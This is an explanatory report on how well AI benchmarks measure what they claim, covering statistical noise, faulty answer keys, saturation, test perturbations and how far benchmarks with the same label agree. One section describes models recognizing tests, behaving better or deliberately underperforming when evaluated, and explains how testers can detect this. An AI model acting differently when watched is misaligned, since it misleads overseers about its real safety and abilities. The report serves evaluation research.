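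The recommendation on statistics would change how people read GPQA Diamond scores. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, the best of six models scored 96.0% and the worst 92.6%. If the 198 questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points for the best score and 3.6 for the worst. The gap between them is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. A question-by-question comparison could be more sensitive, but readers can't make one from two percentages. If the best model answered correctly every question the worst did, plus seven more, a result that lopsided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

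### Five tests of general knowledge

Baack and colleagues read fewer papers much more closely. They took the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning in the 2025 announcements, leaving out a translation of one of them, and compared the claims in each paper with the subjects the benchmark's questions cover. At least one of the top five in this category appeared in 74.5% of the announcements.

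The last column below adds up their figures for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It leaves out medicine, except for Humanity's Last Exam, which groups medicine with biology.

| Benchmark | Stated goal | Largest subjects | STEM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Support research on overseeing AI whose answers are hard to check | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% | 100% |
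| Humanity's Last Exam | Test closed-ended questions at the frontier of knowledge | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10% | 82% |
| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge and "deliberate reasoning" with images | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | Extend MMLU with more reasoning-focused questions | Mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% | 48% |
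| MMLU | Measure models' knowledge across many domains | STEM 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21% | 33% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks focus heavily on STEM despite their broad goals. That is plainly true of the first two. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) promises "broad subject coverage", but the humanities and social sciences make up 9% of its questions. The criticism is much weaker for MMLU, where two thirds of the questions are on subjects outside STEM.

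Combining the five benchmarks makes the imbalance look milder, with science accounting for 30.4% of the questions and the humanities and social sciences for 18.8%, but these figures depend mostly on the largest sets. MMLU has 15,908 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198, according to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), yet each gets one row in a developer's table. A reader who treats the rows as equally important therefore gives far more weight to physics and chemistry than the combined figures suggest. Biology makes up a tenth of GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark tests it with about 20 questions.

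GPQA was built to help with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them, though it became famous for a different use. Experiments on this problem need questions that experts can answer reliably but that capable non-experts can't answer by searching the web. The non-expert acts as the supervisor and decides whether to trust a model's answer. The researcher then uses the experts' answer key to check whether the supervision worked.

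That explains why the questions are hard to look up. The design suits an experiment about supervision but gives no particular reason to think that the questions measure reasoning. People can use a test in a new way, but in Kane's terms the new use needs its own argument. Baack and colleagues go further and suggest that a high GPQA score implies humans can no longer oversee the model, which supports a narrative about superhuman AI. Few readers of a results table are likely to know enough about the benchmark's origins to draw that conclusion.

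### Knowledge and reasoning

All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but according to Baack and colleagues, none defines the difference. The 2020 MMLU paper aims to measure how well models recall and apply what they encountered in training, and it seems to use "reasoning" to mean applying that knowledge. The other four papers emphasize reasoning more and seem to mean logical inference by it, but they indicate this only in passing, most clearly in error analyses. The MMMU paper, for example, classifies a mistake as a reasoning error when the model understands the question and recalls the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion.

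GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are instead designed around questions that nobody can answer with a quick search. Humanity's Last Exam says this keeps models from relying on memorization. Baack and colleagues rightly object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. An obscure composer's middle name may be almost impossible to find, but recalling it takes no reasoning. A logic puzzle can require long chains of inference even when it supplies every fact needed. Unsearchable questions do prevent a model from quickly looking up the answer, but it may still have learned the answer from a specialist paper in training.

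*MMLU-Pro* (2024) comes closest to offering evidence that it measures what it claims to. It increased the number of answer options from four to ten, removed trivial questions and added harder ones. On the new version, models did better when they wrote out their steps before answering, which had made little or no difference on the original MMLU. The paper takes this improvement as a sign that the new questions need more complex reasoning.

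This tests a prediction, as Cronbach and Meehl wanted, that writing the steps down should help if questions call for several steps. However, writing steps down would also help with long calculations, and many of the questions are in mathematics, physics or chemistry. A stronger test would check whether the benefit also appears on questions that need inference but no arithmetic, and measure how much of the benefit comes from recalling facts more reliably when the model has space to write.

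Without a definition of reasoning, the five papers give no way to decide whether applying a memorized method counts as reasoning. Suppose a model has seen hundreds of worked solutions to one type of physics problem and applies the same steps to new numbers. Under MMLU's loose account, this counts as reasoning because the model is applying knowledge. Someone who thinks of reasoning as solving unfamiliar problems would call it recall.

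### Progress towards general intelligence

Baack and colleagues trace part of this vagueness to an interest in artificial general intelligence. The full title of *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) includes "Expert AGI", a term from a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that sorts AI systems into levels. An Expert AGI performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *MMLU-Pro* also aims to track progress towards this level.

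MMMU is broad, with about 11,500 college-level problems from 30 subjects, but a score on it is far from enough to support the claim about Expert AGI. Researchers would also have to decide who counts as a skilled adult, give those people the same test, find the 90th percentile and show that college problems represent the tasks skilled adults do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a benchmark for AGI should test whether a system can learn new skills, knows when to ask for help and understands other people's minds. A fixed set of exam questions tests little of this, a gap that Messick would have called construct underrepresentation.

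Aiming to measure AGI may therefore lead creators to collect many subjects and think less about what each question measures. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since it comes from three researchers' reading of five papers, two of which don't cite any AGI framework. Baack and colleagues argue that these two still reflect AGI narratives. For Humanity's Last Exam, they point to its description as the "final" academic benchmark of its kind and to its original name, "Humanity's Last Stand". They even see AGI narratives in its creators' warning that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI. A simpler reading is that the creators were telling people how not to interpret the score, which is good practice.

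### The same complaints in other fields

The problems in these papers are older than large language models and occur well outside language tests. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 works from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss faults in benchmarking. They work at the European Commission's research centre and wrote partly for policymakers. They left out most papers that introduce new benchmarks, the kind Bean and colleagues reviewed.

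They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, neglect of users' needs, commercial incentives, gaming and saturation. Their examples come from very different fields:

- In tests of fairness, researchers examined four well-known benchmarks and found that terms such as "stereotype" had no clear definition.
- In medicine, a comparison of existing datasets with what clinicians said they needed found no benchmarks at all for the tasks they wanted most urgently.
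- In law, critics pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.
- In computer vision, more than 70% of the datasets in prominent papers had come from other domains, a higher rate of reuse than Bean and colleagues found for language models.

The review can't show how common such faults are. It started from a well-known 2021 critique, which argued that no benchmark can measure general ability, and followed that paper's references and the later papers that cited it. This method finds critics and the people they cite, and will rarely turn up a study that found a benchmark sound. Some complaints may also recur because authors repeat one another. The individual cases are more persuasive than the count of 110, because separate teams found them in separate fields.

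In 2024 an earlier review, *BetterBench* by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth up to 15 points. GPQA averaged 11.0 and MMLU came last with 5.5. Fourteen of the 24 had neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy way to reproduce the original results. Most of the criteria concern documentation, code and upkeep, and *BetterBench* leaves construct validity to experts in each subject. GPQA's higher score therefore means that it is better built and documented, which helps anyone who wants to run it but doesn't support the claim that it measures reasoning. Despite its low score, MMLU was still among the ten most popular benchmarks of 2025.

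A careful reading of papers will also miss faults that their authors didn't know about. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the images of collapsed lungs in its training data also showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Even a precise definition of a collapsed lung would not have exposed this fault without someone examining the X-rays.

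## What checks and experiments on test items show

To find mistakes that a benchmark's creators never noticed, researchers have to check the test items or change something about the test and run the same model again, because reading the benchmark's paper won't reveal them.

### Answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has had more outside checking than most popular benchmarks. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, reported that published research contradicted 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) of its answers in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked the answers to the 321 text-only questions in those subjects, using independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published work supported about half of the answers, and the verdict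 on roughly another fifth depended on interpretation.

Part of the cause was hasty review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The creators also wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail, and selecting for failure raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Keeping only the questions that models "fail" leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

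The creators responded in an appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam*, which confirms a five-minute limit on review and puts expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. Part of the gap between that 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from how much dissent is needed to call a question faulty. The estimates also differ because FutureHouse counted conflicts with published research, which can contradict a correct answer. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, but developers kept reporting scores on the original.

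A team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, then reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These totals overstate the benchmark's flaws, because many corrections changed only the written explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scoring. The team also attempted repairs in only five scientific fields, so a question could be left as "uncertain" because the team lacked the expertise to settle it.

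The team also measured the effect on scores, which is more informative, by running the same models on the original text-only questions and on the corrected version. The two right-hand columns cover only items where the question or answer itself changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
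| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For five of the seven models, the overall gain is 26% of the gain on the revised questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scoring, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The faults lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points, but the ranking is the same in both versions apart from a broken tie. They therefore matter little for ranking these models, but they put Gemini's 40% well below its success rate on expert questions.

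Some of the gain may be an artifact of the method. The team had several leading models attempt each question eight times, closely examined cases where the models disagreed with the answer key, and used models to suggest fixes. This makes a corrected key more likely to match the models' answers. But human experts made the final decisions, and the models still miss about half of the revised questions, so the experts can't simply have adopted the models' answers. Alibaba's own model gained no more than its rivals.

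Deciding that an answer key is wrong also takes judgement. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One test question is what acceptance rate to expect when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, so the real fault may be that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

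### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Experts can't check every benchmark this way. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 instead. They took some benchmarks from the release reports of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax), including only benchmarks that appeared in at least two of the five. The rest came from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In total, the agent audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

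For each task, the agent gathers the instructions, files, answer key and grading code into one standard record. It then checks the instructions, software environment and grading for faults. It rates how serious a fault is by estimating whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers in the field, given only the prompt, could produce something the tests would accept. A fault is minor if they could do so with expertise and some work, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough. A hard but clear task counts as having no fault.

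The agent found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults were most common in safety (42.2% of tasks) and medicine (41.5%), and least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). But most of the 168 benchmarks are specialist tests that developers rarely report, and the results for better-known ones vary widely.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major fault | Minor fault only |
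|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 27.4% | 13.8% |
| GDPval | 220 | 36.4% | 43.2% |

The share of questions with a major fault in Humanity's Last Exam is again a little over a quarter, though the fault may be something other than a wrong answer key. Across the science benchmarks, 69% of the faults were in the instructions. The 2.5% figure for GPQA Diamond amounts to five questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on that test, which means eight of its answers were marked wrong, and faulty questions could account for as many as five of them.

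In the safety group, the agent found major faults in at least 96% of the tasks in three benchmarks. These may be very bad tests, but the agent's checklist could also have been unsuited to them. Without those three, the rate for safety falls from 42.2% to about 37%.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with fixes for 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had drawn up independently. The agent found 14 of the faults, or 17 counting partial matches. They also had human reviewers check 56 of its major findings from 12 leading benchmarks. The reviewers fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent therefore raises some false alarms and misses perhaps a third of real faults. These errors skew its fault totals in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they cancel out.

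The agent finds more faults in a second mode, in which it also reads recordings of models attempting the task. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 such findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how some models ranked. Scores would also rise if the agent merely flagged tasks it had seen models fail. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against that explanation, but a stronger check would be to repair the tasks and run the models again, as Alibaba did.

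### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix bugs in real software projects, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark and later dropped it from its own evaluations.

OpenAI gave two reasons, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). Many of the tasks that models often failed had hidden tests that rejected working solutions. A test might require a function name that the task never mentioned, or check for changes that the task didn't ask for. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark's software projects a model had seen in training, rather than general coding ability. The company gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang and colleagues' agent had flagged both as having major faults,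 without access to OpenAI's post.

Of the two problems OpenAI described, tests that reject good work lower a model's score, and exposure to the projects raises it. Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the model must have passed nearly all of the tests, perhaps including some of the unfair ones. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated function name by guessing the name or by remembering the original fix. The score doesn't show which it did, or whether the projects' maintainers would accept its patches.

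### How much 198 questions can show

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the same model might easily score 87% or 93% on another 198 questions written in the same way. On AIME's 30 problems, the margin at 90% is nearly 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. To tell a model at 90% from one at 92%, a tester who gave each model its own random set would need nearly 1,600 questions per set.

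A model's answers also vary from run to run, because it generates text partly at random. The research group Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings. Anyone who ran each prompt once and reported the best score would have credited the prompt for a difference that was probably due to chance.

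Testers usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the scores to reduce run-to-run variation. This measures the model's performance on these 198 questions more precisely. But repeating the test adds no new chemistry questions, so the uncertainty about how the model would do on other graduate-level science remains.

### Saturation

When the best models' scores are closer together than this noise, a benchmark can no longer rank them. Many people call a benchmark saturated once models match human experts, but Akhtar and colleagues define saturation by this loss of power to distinguish the top models, at scores near the highest the benchmark allows. They measure it as follows:

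1. Take the scores of the best model and the fifth best, *s*₁ and *s*₅.
2. Estimate the noise in the gap between them: SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*).
3. Divide the gap by the noise: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
4. Calculate the saturation index, exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the top models are tied and approaches 0 as they separate. The second step uses √*n* where the usual formula has *n*, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14. Akhtar and colleagues did this because almost any gap between models would otherwise look meaningful on benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items.

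The researchers applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. The core of the sample came from 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, plus widely cited papers. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

That count depends heavily on the square root. With it, the best and worst of the six GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's September 2026 table, 96.0% and 92.6%, give an index of about 0.86, well into the "high" range. With all 198 questions, they give about 0.12, which counts as "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items across their data, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

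Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. High saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%). That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age still predicted saturation in a statistical model that accounted for the other features. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items, so a longer test gets a lower index for the same gap between models.

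Benchmarks with private test questions did not seem less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Top models can also tie on a benchmark for different reasons. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to different types of task. On the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, the best scores were close to perfect, so the models had nearly mastered the problems. On most writing benchmarks, the top models also tied, but well below full marks. Majumdar suggests that part of what makes writing good depends on the reader and can't be known from the prompt. Poor grading would also produce this pattern.

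### Changing the test and keeping the model

None of these checks shows how a model gets its answers. Testers can investigate that by changing one feature of the test and running the same model again. Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity calls for this kind of evidence.

| What the tester changes | What a difference in scores isolates | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
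| New items of matched difficulty | Familiarity with the published items | A poor match in difficulty |
| The same items in new words | Reliance on particular wording | New wording that is harder or less clear |
| Answer options removed | Help from seeing the options | Stricter grading of free answers |
| Question removed, options kept | Clues in the options themselves | Memory of the whole item |
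| A different prompt | Sensitivity to instructions and format | Variation between runs |
| A different scaffold | The contribution of tools and software | Other settings that changed with it |

The new software flaws that OpenAI assembled for ExploitBench are an example of fresh items. Some of them may be impossible to exploit, so GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop could reflect the difficulty of the new flaws as well as the model's familiarity with the original ones. One way to separate the two is to give both sets to a model whose training ended before the original flaws became public. If that model scored the same on both, most of GPT-6 Astra's drop would be due to familiarity.

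Rewording a task keeps the underlying problem the same, so the new version needs less matching to the original. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Garg and colleagues altered SWE-bench tasks and found that models had overfitted to the original form, which inflated their measured ability. Unlike a wrong answer key, this fault can occur even when the original tasks are sound and the model really solves them, because the score overstates how well the model handles the same work described differently.

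*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* compared multiple-choice questions with free-text versions and varied whether models reasoned before or after seeing the answer options. Large models did significantly better on multiple choice than on free text when they could reason with the options in view. When they had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text performance. Both multiple-choice setups were graded the same way, so a model that gains only when it can reason about the options must be using them, perhaps to rule out implausible ones.

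An older technique is to withhold part of the question. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues studied tests in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On one such benchmark, a simple program given only the second sentence answered about 67% of the items correctly, twice the rate of guessing. It could not have been reasoning about how the two sentences were related. It relied instead on clues in the phrasing left by the crowd workers who wrote the items.

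Changing several features of a test at once makes the result much harder to interpret. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in both its questions and its number of answer options, so a model's lower score on MMLU-Pro doesn't show how much guessing had helped it on MMLU.

Prompts seem to matter less for current models on simple question sets, judging by Epoch AI's test with GPQA Diamond. For agents, the scaffold, or the software around the model, matters a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15%. The model and tasks stayed the same, so the difference comes from the scaffold or from how well it fits the model. Scores therefore reflect both the model and its scaffold, whether developers use a common scaffold, which is fairer for comparing models, or their own product,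 which gives a better idea of what a customer could get.

Even the connection to the model can change the result. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, between its own programming interface and a standard one. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers here. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, did not send one host the correct setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the "low" and "high" results there were the same. Messick would have called all of this construct-irrelevant variance, but a buyer who uses the same host would still want to know about it.

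### Wrong keys, inflated scores and misleading names

People often call a benchmark "broken", which could mean that its answer key is wrong, that its scores are inflated, or that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and none implies the others.

The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam has many errors, which made scores too low. Correcting them raised every model's score but didn't show whether the questions measure reasoning, obscure knowledge or both. ExploitBench scores may be too high, even if all its answers are correct, because a model that is already familiar with the flaws in the test can look better at attacking new software than it is.

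By contrast, the automated audit found few serious faults in GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI reports that developers' scores match those from independent runs. These findings don't weaken the case against calling it a test of reasoning, because a good test of scientific knowledge would also have an accurate answer key and reproducible scores.

Several faults can also occur together and hide one another. Suppose that wrong answer keys lower a model's score by 10 points and memorized items raise it by 10. The score would be about right until someone corrected the keys. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified describes a similar mixture of faults. Such a mixture is a good reason to drop a benchmark, even if nobody can tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

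### When a model recognizes the test

A safety score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves with its users, even when the benchmark has a correct answer key, new test items and an accurate name. A model that can tell a test from normal use may act differently when it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of the harmful requests in a safety test as test items and refuses all of them, but refuses only 90% of the requests it doesn't recognize as test items. It scores 98% on the test. If it never misidentifies a real request as a test item, it refuses 90% of harmful requests in ordinary use, so it answers 10% of them, five times the 2% measured by the test.

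To detect whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test, testers can keep the request the same and vary how much the situation looks like a test. For example, they might replace invented company names with realistic ones, or place the request in the middle of a long, untidy conversation. Any difference in behaviour can then be attributed to those cues, provided that the changes don't also make the request more or less harmful. A model's remarks about being tested are weaker evidence, because it may react to the cues without mentioning them, or mention them without changing its behaviour. A count of these remarks therefore needs to be accompanied by a comparison of the model's behaviour.

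The problem also affects dangerous-capability tests, such as those behind the biological and cyber risk sections of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2. A model that recognizes it is being tested could behave better than usual on a test of good conduct, or perform below its ability on a test of hacking skill. Either would make the model look safer than it is. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

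## Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, models that score above average on one should score above average on the other, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. Scores on the two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues checked such predictions on 56 capability and safety benchmarks.

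### How the study compared benchmarks

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires a researcher to measure every trait by every method. AI benchmarks don't meet this requirement because their creators worked separately and chose their own formats. There is also no reasoning benchmark with enough supporting evidence to serve as a standard for the others. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped the benchmarks by label and compared the groups.

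They chose the labels by grouping similar phrases that the benchmarks' creators used for what each benchmark measures. If a benchmark was already in HELM, a large Stanford collection of evaluations, they kept HELM's category. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour).

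Some of these labels are very broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers both WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a test of whether a model tells users what they want to hear. There is little reason to expect these two tests to rank models similarly.

The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 items per benchmark. They dropped four saturated benchmarks, on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models used the expected answer format. That left 48 benchmarks. The study includes MMLU and BBQ, but not GPQA or any multi-turn test, so it doesn't cover the agent benchmarks common in recent announcements.

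For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. To get confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew random sets of model families and recalculated the averages. Each draw included either all of Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, or none of them, because treating related models as unrelated would make the results look more certain than they are.

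### One ability or two

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, and a ranking hides this. For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers with the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*

*P* is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3.

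They used this equation to test whether two benchmarks draw on the same ability:

1. Cut the longer benchmark to the length of the shorter one and pool all the models' answers.
2. Hide 20% of the answers.
3. Fit the equation to the rest, giving each model one ability for both benchmarks.
4. Fit it again, giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark.
5. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers.

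Suppose two benchmarks are equally hard. One model gets 90% on benchmark A and 40% on benchmark B, and another does the opposite. With a single ability per model, the equation predicts about 65% for both models on each benchmark. With a separate ability for each benchmark, it can predict the 90% and 40%. If the benchmarks had ranked the models alike, the second ability would have barely improved the predictions.

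The measure of success is AUC, the chance that the equation gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
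| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

The published intervals around these gains are narrow, often 0.001 or 0.002 wide, but they come from resampling only the items, so they don't reflect how much the gains would change with a different set of models.

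The one-parameter model also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and rejected it for all eight. Within each benchmark, some items separated models roughly ten times as sharply as others. If benchmark A has sharper items than benchmark B, using two abilities instead of one can improve predictions even when both benchmarks measure the same skill, because the equation can then scale each ability separately. Small gains in the table are therefore weak evidence of separate abilities.

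### Reasoning, knowledge and refusal

Capability tests with the same label agreed much better than safety tests did, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Among tests of refusal, bias and safety detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that looks safe on one refusal test may look unsafe on another.

Leaving out summarization, the average correlation between two capability tests was the same whether or not they shared a label. In the answers to individual questions, two reasoning tests differed slightly more from each other (0.016) than a reasoning test did from a knowledge test (0.011). In these data, knowing whether a benchmark is labeled "reasoning" or "knowledge" doesn't help predict how it will rank models.

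The test conditions may have contributed to this. Desai and colleagues capped multiple-choice answers at five tokens (words or parts of words) and told models to reply with only a letter. Even on MATH, models were told to give only the final answer. Most of the 53 models therefore had no room to write out their steps. Doing so had clearly helped models on *MMLU-Pro* but made little difference on the older MMLU. The two labels might be easier to tell apart in a study that let models work through each problem.

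Refusal and over-refusal seem to be the clearest case of two separate concepts. A model scores well on a refusal test by declining harmful requests, and on an over-refusal test by answering harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was −0.42, and treating them as separate abilities helped more than it did for any other pair of labels.

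But a strong negative correlation can also mean that one trait drives both scores in opposite directions. A cautious model declines more requests of every kind, which raises its score on refusal benchmarks and lowers its score on over-refusal benchmarks. The one-ability equation can't represent this, because it assumes that higher ability always means more success on both tests, so the gain of 0.062 may come partly from the reversed direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpreted their results this way, placing two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, on a single scale of "refusal strictness" with an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, at the opposite end. Across 134 models, the two refusal benchmarks correlated 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Developers still need both kinds of test, because a model that refused everything would get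 full marks on HarmBench.

Most of these patterns appear in newer models as well as older, weaker ones. When Desai and colleagues split the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests grew from 0.21 to 0.38.

### When the scoring method matters more than the label

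A model's "gender bias" score depends mostly on which benchmark the tester picked. Several benchmarks measure more than one kind of bias, such as gender and race, so researchers can separate the effect of the benchmark from that of the bias being measured. If gender bias is a real property of a model, its gender score on BBQ should agree with its gender score on another bias benchmark. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark than between scores for the same kind on different benchmarks.

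Desai and colleagues also compared how well a shared scoring format and a shared label predicted agreement between tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched exactly against a key, and free answers graded by an AI judge (another language model). A shared format (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label (0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge did the grading, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared label disappeared (−0.058).

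That last result is less decisive than it looks, because in this group of tests AI judges grade only refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests have an AI judge. The analysis can therefore hardly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. This is only one benchmark, but it allows a direct comparison because it also tests refusal in a free-answer version.

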